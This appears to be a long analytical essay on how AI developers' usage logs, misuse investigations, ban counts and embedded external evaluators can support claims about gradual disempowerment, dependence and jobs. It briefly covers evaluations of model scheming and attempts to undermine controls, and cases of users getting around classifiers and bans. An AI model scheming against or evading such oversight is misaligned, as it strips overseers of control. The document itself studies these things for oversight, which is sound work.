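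Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent settle claims under £500 because it is faster than the staff and makes fewer mistakes. Rival insurers do the same to match its prices, and they raise the limit as the agents improve. After ten years, few people in the industry can judge a claim, and the regulator needs AI to read the companies' reports. Each manager's decision was reasonable, but customers, employees and officials have lost some say in how insurers treat people. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses like these to reinforce one another, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby against limits on it.

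*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term "permanent disempowerment" only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back, so delegation alone does not qualify. If the regulator could still order human review, and the insurers could still find people to do it, the loss would be reversible. The action distortion that Sharma and colleagues studied differs from both delegation and permanent disempowerment because it concerns whether a person's actions fit their own values.

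Usage data could test the early steps of the argument, that organisations hand over more important decisions over time and review them less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. A developer could follow a fixed panel of business customers and count the payments above $10,000 that its agents make each quarter without a person's approval. It would need the customers' accounts to know how many payments of that size people made, and whether someone had approved the agents' payments in another program. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly argues that researchers studying AI advice in everyday life should find out where delegation happens instead of assuming it.

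The same panel could show whether customers ever delegate less, by tightening approval requirements after an expensive mistake or giving a task back to their staff. If this happened often, it would be evidence against the claim that delegation only increases. But no log can show whether an institution has stopped serving people. For example, a complete record of a ministry's AI use would not show whether voters can still change its policy.

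Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out people who resist, organise and fight over AI, so a trend that looks steady may stall or reverse. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the rise in agent autonomy into the 2030s. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't, which is plausible if a single insurer resists but less so if a law binds all insurers.

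In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, he argues, the owners keep their income and control, and power becomes concentrated in a few hands. That would hardly be better for most people, and Davidson also considers it a serious risk. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. He is right about many individual decisions, so a rise in the number of delegated decisions does not by itself mean more harm.

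Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, but that depends on someone noticing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the economy could appear to thrive throughout. Developers are well placed to notice the handover early if they measure it the same way for years. In Claude Code's case, a new default made approval figures hard to compare with earlier ones after less than a year.

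## Reading company reports of misuse

Unlike most people whose conversations appear in usage data, scammers and propagandists have reason to hide what they are doing, and they change their methods once a developer learns to recognise them. A random sample of conversations is a poor way to find them, so companies also employ investigators. Readers can learn a great deal about one operation from the investigators' published reports, but almost nothing about how common such operations are.

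### From an alert to a published case

An investigation may begin with an automated alert, a search by company staff, a tool such as Clio that groups similar activity, or a tip from outside. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian propagandist working through a radio station in the Central African Republic. In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus. Staff traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

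The investigators next try to find out who is responsible and what happened outside the product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute with its own website. ChatGPT hadn't written the articles on the site. OpenAI's staff checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

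The company then bans the accounts, but this may not end the operation. The people behind the covert research platform regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

Finally, the company decides which cases are notable enough to report. In June 2026 OpenAI reported two Chinese-linked campaigns that had attracted little attention, one of which had spread false claims that OpenAI had let user data leak. OpenAI argued that the campaigns mattered because they showed foreign operators testing messages against American AI infrastructure. That is a reasonable reason to report them, but it means the number of published cases depends partly on what the company considers important.

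### Cases, counts and rates

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which is 154 pages long according to NDTV Profit (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly using one company's model to train another's). Many cases include figures. For example, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks of April 2026. These figures show the size of one fraud, but not what share of accounts are involved in fraud.

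OpenAI's report of October 2026 describes two influence campaigns. The Russian one included a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. A year earlier, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That number of cases depends on how many investigations the staff can complete.

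SC Media's *OpenAI cracks down on malicious ChatGPT usage* mentions a report in which Google's Threat Intelligence Group identified dozens of hacking operations that used Gemini and linked them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This, too, is a count of the groups Google could identify, not a rate.

A company can estimate rates for sensitive subjects, as OpenAI has done for the share of users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. Misuse is harder to measure because people disguise it. The instructions behind the dating personas looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. A classifier that sorted these conversations by topic would probably have counted them as companionship.

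### What a case can establish

One confirmed case is enough to show that a kind of misuse exists, which no test before release can do. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where an evaluation can show that a model could help with dangerous research but not that anyone would use it that way. Its five biological cases are evidence that scientists linked to state programmes sought covert access to Claude for work with both medical and harmful applications. They provide no evidence that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm.

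Cases can also show how safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. One researcher studying bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received limited help, mostly with routine analysis and planning. This is useful evidence that the classifiers worked in that case. But published cases can't include people who evaded every safeguard without being noticed.

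Both companies rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The amount of text an operation produces is a poor guide to its reach. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to help fill them with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It rated the operation only Category Two because few real people seemed to respond. The radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with a daily broadcast.

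OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a Five, the highest rating it has given so far, because politicians in several countries had apparently commented on the campaign's stories. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. In response to news of one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

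Much of what OpenAI knew about this campaign came from reports that the operators had written for their superiors with ChatGPT. The operators had a motive to exaggerate, and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI looked for outside confirmation but couldn't find it for every claim. In the Peruvian case, a local news outlet had reported on one of the events.

Even a well-supported rating describes the whole operation, not AI's contribution to it. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work, so they might have run much the same campaign without AI. Anthropic calls the harm that AI adds "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators can make an informed guess, but they have no comparison group of equally determined criminals working without AI.

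The ratings also can't show a trend. According to the news site The Record, none of the operations OpenAI reported in 2024 scored above Two. OpenAI's reports from the second half of 2026 include a Three and a Five. Influence operations may have become more effective, but one exceptional case is enough to raise the maximum, and a company that investigates more operations is more likely to find one.

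### Why a rise in bans is hard to interpret

The largest count comes from the Transparency Hub, a page on which Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of accounts it has banned.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
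| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, which could mean more misuse or better detection. Suppose 1,000 accounts break the rules and the company catches 20% of them, so it bans 200. It would ban 600 if the number of offenders tripled, or if it caught 60% of the original 1,000.

Other changes could also have raised the total. Anthropic (2025) described the bans in the first two rows as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. For the third row, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules about where people may use Claude. The number of customers has also grown, and the page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate a ban rate from it.

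One person or operation can also be behind many banned accounts. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic banned them all, the count of banned accounts would rise by thousands because of one organisation, and it would rise further if Moonshot opened new accounts and Anthropic banned those too.

Some of the increase may come from mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that people appealed in late 2025 and almost 11% in early 2026. Reviewers may have become more lenient, or the new detectors may have caught more innocent users. The 11% isn't an error rate for all bans, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and an operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

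A developer could distinguish between some of these explanations by running its old detectors alongside the new ones. If the old detectors find 200 accounts in both periods while the new ones find 600 in the second, better detection probably explains most of the rise. This comparison would be less reliable if people had learned to avoid the old detectors.

Figures about what banned users did have a similar problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. That percentage covers only banned accounts, not all users or all attackers. If Anthropic detects malware more easily than deceptive emails, the figure will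 overstate how common malware is among attackers.

### Estimating how much was missed

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's report, connects the gap to a less favourable assessment of chemical and biological risks. While a detector isn't working properly, a low number of detections can be mistaken for a low level of misuse.

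Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can also estimate how many misusing accounts a company has missed, provided the company has two detectors that work independently. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one detector finds 100 misusing accounts, another finds 80, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The second detector has found 20 of the first detector's 100 accounts, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 80 accounts are 20% of the total:

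estimated total = (100 × 80) / 20 = 400

Together the detectors have found 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 different accounts, so about 240 remain undiscovered. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only 20 accounts. Even if the detectors are fully independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of accounts runs from roughly 260 to 510.

Two detectors are rarely independent, because some accounts are easier to catch than others. Suppose 900 accounts are misusing the system, of which 100 belong to careless people and 800 to careful ones. Each detector catches 80 of the careless accounts and 40 of the careful ones, a total of 120. If the detectors work independently within each group, both will catch 64 careless accounts and two careful ones, an overlap of 66. The formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 120 × 120 / 66, or about 218,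 less than a quarter of the true number. The overlap is large because both detectors catch many of the same careless people, and it makes them look more thorough than they are.

Anthropic makes this problem worse by using what its investigators learn to improve its automated detectors. This is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it means that the two methods increasingly rely on the same signs. Comparing the company's own detections with tips from outsiders who hadn't seen them would give a more reliable estimate, though both sources might still miss the most careful operators.

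The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic's reports of child abuse material include 12,614 from a system that recognises known images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to find new ones. These systems look for different things, so a small overlap wouldn't mean that they had missed a lot. False positives also reduce the overlap, because an innocent account that one detector flags by mistake is unlikely to be flagged by the other.

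A more direct test is to create accounts that imitate misuse and count how many the company catches. If investigators who don't know about the test find 50 of 200 such accounts, their detection rate for that kind of behaviour is 25%. But the testers can only imitate behaviour they already know about.

### What drug-safety reporting does better

Drug regulators have dealt with incomplete reports for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors report suspected side effects to a national authority, but many cases go unreported, and the reports don't show how many patients took the drug without trouble. A news story about a side effect may lead to many more reports even if the side effect hasn't become more common. Regulators therefore use the reports mainly to decide what to investigate, and don't use them to calculate the risk to patients.

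One common method is to compare proportions. If 30 of 600 reports about a new drug (5%) mention liver damage, compared with only 1% of reports about other drugs, the regulator has a reason to look further, but not to conclude that 5% of patients suffer liver damage. Researchers can then check medical records, which also include patients who stayed well.

Anthropic has done something a little like that second step. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The result covers only activity Anthropic could link to those institutions, but it includes harmless projects as well as worrying ones, and the company could repeat the search a year later and compare the results.

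AI companies could also report misuse the way drug makers report side effects. Drug makers must report serious suspected reactions even if they are already known, and each report must identify a patient, a reporter, a drug and a reaction. An AI company could record every confirmed case of misuse in a similar standard form, including the type of harm, the model, how the company found the case, and how long the activity had lasted. Drug makers also submit periodic safety reports that estimate how many patients have taken the drug. The equivalent for AI would be the number of active accounts that the detectors covered.

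A common form for reporting misuse is feasible. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) already follows templates that European law requires for some features of Claude.ai. But standard forms would not reveal all the misuse that companies miss. Patients rarely try to hide a drug's side effects, and their doctors don't work for the manufacturer, whereas an AI company is often the only one to see misuse of its product.

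### What developers withhold

Developers have good reasons to leave out some details. An exact description of a detector would help people evade it, and an account of dangerous research could help others repeat it. In its biological cases, Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries, agents or techniques involved. It said the people involved were working scientists who could be harmed if identified. It gave Apple and Google some evidence about the dating apps privately, because those companies could act on it.

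These reasons justify withholding details of individual cases, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A scammer would gain little from knowing how many frauds a company confirmed last year, what share it learned about from outsiders, or how long it typically took to ban the people responsible. Very small numbers are an exception. If a company reports a single case of some rare misuse, a second group doing the same thing may realise that it has escaped notice. The company could publish such figures a year late or combine them with figures for other categories.

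More openness would also make a company's accusations easier to believe when they serve its own interests. In its section on distillation, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers, some of which compete with it, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The accusations may well be correct, but readers can't check from the published figures how Anthropic linked the accounts involved to Alibaba. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a judgement without revealing the methods.

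## Checking coverage, selection and independence

An assessor usually can't rerun a developer's analysis, because the conversations are private. Even an accurate figure can mislead if it leaves out the people a claim is about, but an assessor can often find out from the developer's own notes who was left out.

### Who is missing

OpenAI's Signals covers ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans whose owners have declared an age of at least 18. It therefore can't support claims about children, although it presumably includes some who gave a false age. It also leaves out enterprise accounts and the programming agent Codex. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's separate publication about business customers, reports that by June 2026 Codex was producing 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in enterprise use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Codex's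 share of tasks is probably lower, because it writes long programs. Even so, a claim about delegation at work based on Signals would leave out a product that people use to hand over whole tasks.

Anthropic sees the use of its own products and the API requests that customers send to it directly. Companies can also use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, but the Economic Index doesn't cover those requests. If large employers prefer to use Claude this way because they already buy computing from those providers, the index will under-represent them.

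Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, and nobody else receives a log of that use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in research priorities drawn up after a conference in Singapore, put such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so users who switch may lose little capability. The missing logs matter most when a developer's rules drive people away. If a company stops its chatbot from playing a romantic partner, and 30% of its most attached users move to an open-weight companion, its count of those users will fall by 30% even if none of them has become less attached.

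Usage data also leave out people whom AI affects although they never use it, such as a translator whose clients switch to Claude.

To judge how much a gap matters, an assessor can calculate how different the missing use would have to be to overturn the claim:

overall rate = c × visible rate + (1 − c) × hidden rate

Here c is the share of all use that the developer can see. Suppose someone claims that AI agents make fewer than 10% of an industry's automated payments without a person's approval. The developer sees 80% of these payments, and 5% of those had no approval. These unapproved payments add four percentage points to the overall rate, so the claim is false only if the rate among hidden payments is at least 30%, six times the visible rate. That is unlikely if the hidden payments come from similar firms, but quite possible if they come from firms that run their own models to avoid a developer's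 restrictions. The developer also has to estimate c, which is difficult because it can't see how much its customers use rival products.

The survey that Anthropic linked to usage data in June 2026 shows how far a user base can differ from the working population. Managers made up 23% of respondents but 7% of American workers, and people in computing were also over-represented.

Weighting responses by occupation can correct part of this. Computing workers made up about 30% of respondents, so if 50% of them and 20% of the others said that their employer had stopped hiring juniors, the raw figure would be 29%. Giving computing workers the 4% weight they have in the economy would reduce it to about 21%. But Anthropic excluded infrequent users, so the lawyers in the survey all use Claude fairly often, and giving their answers more weight doesn't show how lawyers who don't use it would answer.

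The mix of users also affects trends. Among respondents in similar occupations, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If half the respondents had been women, instead of 12%, the average would have been roughly 2.8 points lower without anyone changing how they worked. Automation on Claude.ai fell by only four points between August and November 2025, so an assessor should check whether the mix of users changed before concluding that people's habits did.

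### What the company chose to publish

A developer decides which questions to study with its data, how to group the results and when to publish them. As Search Engine Journal points out, OpenAI's category for seeking information combines factual questions with questions about products and recipes, so readers can't tell how many people use ChatGPT to look up facts. OpenAI could report the three separately, because its classifier labels them separately before the company merges them.

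The date the data ends can matter just as much. In August 2026, information seeking overtook writing for the first time in the Signals series, by 20.7% to 20.6%, but writing was ahead again in September. Someone reporting only the data through August could have announced a turning point in how people use AI. The August lead may have been sampling error, since the margin of error on that gap is about 0.13 percentage points with a million messages a month.

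Selection does more damage when whole studies stay unpublished. Suppose a developer runs ten small trials of an AI tutor that lowers exam scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and the results scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. About three of the trials will show a gain by chance. If the developer publishes only those three, readers will see an average gain of about 0.06 from a tutor that lowers scores, even if each published trial was honest and competently run.

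In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI that September after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired's four sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over the issue, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*.

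OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also describes a memo that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can publish its findings about a problem while it works on a solution.

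Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because it concerns research they haven't seen. But it isn't a reason to reject everything OpenAI has published, since Cunningham objected to limits on publication, not to errors in the published figures. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji et al., 2026) still lists him as an author.

Companies have also published findings that they can't have welcomed. OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and Anthropic reported how often Claude could distort people's beliefs. Over a third of respondents to Anthropic's June survey thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against overstating immediate disruption, but also against understating the long-run impact.

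These examples make it hard to argue that the companies suppress all bad news, but they don't show how much remains unpublished. Some findings that look bad for workers may also help sales. An employer who reads that Anthropic now hires proportionally fewer juniors may conclude that its agents are worth buying. A finding that a chatbot sometimes confirms delusions is unlikely to help sell it, so the studies of dependence and distorted judgement are better evidence of openness than the studies of jobs.

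A developer can reduce suspicion of selective reporting by announcing its questions, categories and release dates in advance and publishing the results whatever they are. An assessor should ask for a list of every analysis the developer ran on the same question, including any it abandoned, with the reasons. If a figure stops appearing, as Anthropic's headline figure for automation did, the developer should explain why, even if the reason is a change of method.

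### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download the Signals tables and reuse them under an open licence. Researchers can use them to check OpenAI's arithmetic, compare countries and see how each release revises earlier months. But they have to rely on OpenAI's labels, so if the classifier has labelled personal messages as work, every analysis of the tables will contain the same error. OpenAI has also published its classifier prompts, which researchers can run on public conversations to see whether the labels change with the model or the wording. This can show that a category is unstable, but it doesn't give the error rate on ChatGPT messages.

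National surveys include people who don't use AI, so researchers can use them to check how many people use it for work and whether a company's users are typical. However, surveys and logs differ considerably on which tasks people use it for. Surveys are much weaker evidence about harms that people can't recognise in themselves, such as false beliefs.

Public and donated chat logs let outsiders read what people wrote. WildChat offered free access to a chatbot in return for permission to share the conversations, and people who know that strangers may read their chats probably confide less. Outsiders can use such logs to confirm that a behaviour occurs and to find a classifier's mistakes, but not to confirm how often the behaviour occurs on Claude or ChatGPT. If a behaviour turned up in 2% of donated chats and a developer reported a rate of 0.08%, the donors might be unusual or the developer's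 classifier might be missing most cases. The developer should at least be able to say which explanation it favours and why.

An AI developer can't follow a customer who moves to a competitor, but a company that routes requests to several developers' models sometimes can. OpenRouter, for instance, passes requests from software developers to models from many companies, including open-weight ones. Its traffic could show whether a fall in one model's use reflects less use of AI or a switch to another model. But this traffic excludes people who use the ChatGPT or Claude app directly, and one busy program can send more requests than thousands of people.

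Agreement between two of these sources is stronger evidence when they are likely to be wrong in different ways. Claude's logs and OpenRouter's traffic both contain a lot of programming, so they could agree about AI at work and both be wrong about nurses. If payroll records and an AI company's logs agreed, a shared error would be less likely, because employers report wages for reasons unrelated to AI.

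### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these sources shows what a company measured and decided not to publish. An outsider working inside the company might find out, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outsiders in.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the access Anthropic gives six staff of the non-profit METR. They have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

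This is a clear improvement on the earlier terms. Under those terms, Anthropic could veto METR's review of its August risk report or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It did neither, but readers had to rely on its restraint.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), conducted under the newer terms, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. An assessor could reasonably expect the same disclosure for any usage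 figure based on private data.

Not every evaluator has these rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on the fee, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

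OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the publishing terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

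That rule would matter a great deal to an assessor looking for unpublished research. If an employee said the company had dropped an awkward study of jobs, an assessor on Apollo's terms would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof before reporting it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to work more closely with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Mowshowitz is right that these terms fall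 short of it.

The assignments themselves concern how the models behave and how well the companies control them.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from building Anthropic's models, including incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
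| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessment subjects for OpenAI, and none of them covers jobs, users' dependence or delegation by customers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the aim as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to covering effects on users. It describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce could find that the tests miss manipulative replies, but not how many people such replies have misled. METR's work on research speed at Anthropic comes close to a claim about jobs, because it concerns how much AI changes a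 workforce's output, but METR was assessing a possible route to catastrophe, not what happens to the researchers. These evaluators' remit is currently limited to model risk, so a developer can't cite their presence as support for its usage figures.

OpenAI brings outside economists, such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University, onto its research team part-time to lead their own projects on its economic data. They may improve the research and argue for publishing it, but they belong to the team whose choices an assessor would want to check. Cunningham, a former member of the team, now works at METR, according to Gizmodo. METR therefore has someone who knows the data well, but it has no assignment at OpenAI that would use that knowledge.

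The companies could extend the remit without letting anyone read customers' conversations. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, METR studied Claude conversations without reading them. An embedded evaluator could use the same system to recalculate a published share for a week it chose, with its own wording for the categories, and compare the result with the company's figure. The evaluator could also inspect the list of abandoned analyses. The company would have to agree beforehand that the evaluator could publish its figure even if it was worse than the company's.

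## Using the evidence in a safety case

Even if an outside evaluator recalculates a developer's usage figure and gets the same result, the developer still needs an argument for why the figure supports its claim about jobs or dependence. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, points out that observing a system, detecting a problem and intervening are separate activities, and that none of them is by itself evidence for a safety claim.

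### Whether the four families of argument fit

Clymer and colleagues designed their framework for catastrophes. They define an AI system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and divides everything it deploys into subsystems. It then argues that the subsystems would not produce any of these outcomes, alone or together, using the four families of argument: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

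Job losses could be large enough to count as a catastrophe, for which Clymer and colleagues give the example of billions of dollars in damage. If 400,000 people each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the total would be $20 billion. But the AI system's involvement would often be indirect. For example, an assistant might only draft letters for a manager, who then doesn't replace a trainee who leaves.

To make an inability argument, the developer would have to show that the assistant can't do a trainee's work, but that work may be what customers pay for. A control argument depends on blocking harmful actions, and none of the letters is harmful. A trustworthiness argument could succeed completely, because the assistant did what its developer intended, but the trainee's job would still disappear. AI advisers could forecast the effect on hiring, but like human economists, they would lack the data on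 employers.

Users' dependence on an assistant fits the families of safety-case arguments better. A developer can support a trustworthiness argument by training its assistant not to present itself as a substitute for friends, and a control argument by interrupting very long sessions. But people may depend most on an assistant that is kind, honest and always available.

Defining the system more broadly may be enough for a safety case to cover effects on society. Clymer and colleagues already include people, such as contractors who review flagged outputs, in what they call the macrosystem. A developer could add the accountancy firms that use its assistant, list a 5% fall in their hiring of people under 25 as an unacceptable outcome, and look for harmful interactions, such as firms copying one another's hiring cuts.

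Safety engineers would find it natural to include societal effects in a safety case. In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and other safety researchers proposed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), which covers the whole system in its setting and considers social and ethical effects alongside technical ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that deal only with catastrophes. It notes that sycophancy can cause psychological harm, and asks whether a known hazard starts to matter only when the damage reaches billions of dollars.

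A wider boundary makes a developer look in the right places, but it doesn't show that the outcome is acceptable. It also brings in people the developer can't control. An accountancy firm, unlike a contractor, doesn't have to follow the developer's instructions, and it can promise to keep hiring trainees and then change its mind a year later. The approach therefore works better for dependence, where the developer controls the product's design, than for jobs.

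Both kinds of claim need a comparative argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an argument that infers safety from evidence that a system is no worse than a baseline. The claim that hiring falls by no more than 5% relative to similar firms nearly fits this definition, but it allows a small loss. The four families can support parts of the case, but the comparison has to support the main claim. Lee and colleagues found that many comparative claims lack a numerical threshold or don't establish that the baseline is safe.

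For a catastrophe, the threshold is usually a small probability, such as 0.1%. For effects on society, the developer has to say how much loss is acceptable, because a widely used assistant will almost certainly cause somebody to lose some work. Feakins and colleagues argue that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much risk to tolerate after the developer has reduced it. A reviewer should therefore ask who agreed to the threshold, especially for dependence, where users bear the harm.

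### Indicators that reopen a claim

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a preset threshold. Crossing the threshold reopens a claim in the safety case. For an office lift, the indicator might be the number of broken wires in a metre of rope. If a technician counts more than six, the owner can no longer rely on the original load test and must stop the lift until someone replaces the rope.

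Most published usage figures aren't indicators in this sense. For example, when the automation share on Claude.ai rose during 2025, Anthropic had published no claim that depended on it staying below a particular level.

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* that developers use such indicators to keep their safety cases up to date. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer links its claims to live measurements, and a management system helps revise the case when something changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyberattacks.

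Software could also do part of this for a claim about dependence. It could confirm that the assistant still uses the model from the original trial, that the latest figures are less than a month old, and that the indicator is below its threshold. It couldn't easily determine whether a rise in lonely conversations came from the product or the time of year. Checking the model version is particularly important for organisations that build on another company's model. A university can't freeze a model it doesn't own, and Lee and colleagues warn that updates may arrive without notice.

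Later papers make similar recommendations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI in physical machines, says that a developer should state which changes or observations would require it to restrict the system or validate it again. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that its models are unable to scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. It finds that the case describes its tests in detail but does not link them to specific safety requirements. It recommends that developers feed data from real use into a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and what the developer is doing about them.

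Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025 and found that 10% or fewer connected their claims to operational monitoring and to decisions based on it. They list 17 (15%) that explicitly used data from real operation as evidence, so a few apparently had the data but no rule for acting on it. The review covers published research, some of it not about AI, so it doesn't show how many companies have such rules internally.

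### A worked claim about dependence

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to remember earlier chats, and needs to show that this won't make adult users dependent. It could run the six-month memory trial described earlier and measure dependence on the five-point scale from the MIT study. The relevant part of its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Over six months, memory raises adults' emotional dependence by no more than 0.1 points, both on average and among the heaviest tenth of users |
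| Sub-claim 1 | The effect was no larger than this in a randomised trial with volunteers |
| Sub-claim 2 | The result also applies to adults who didn't volunteer |
| Sub-claim 3 | The product and the way people use it haven't changed much since the trial |
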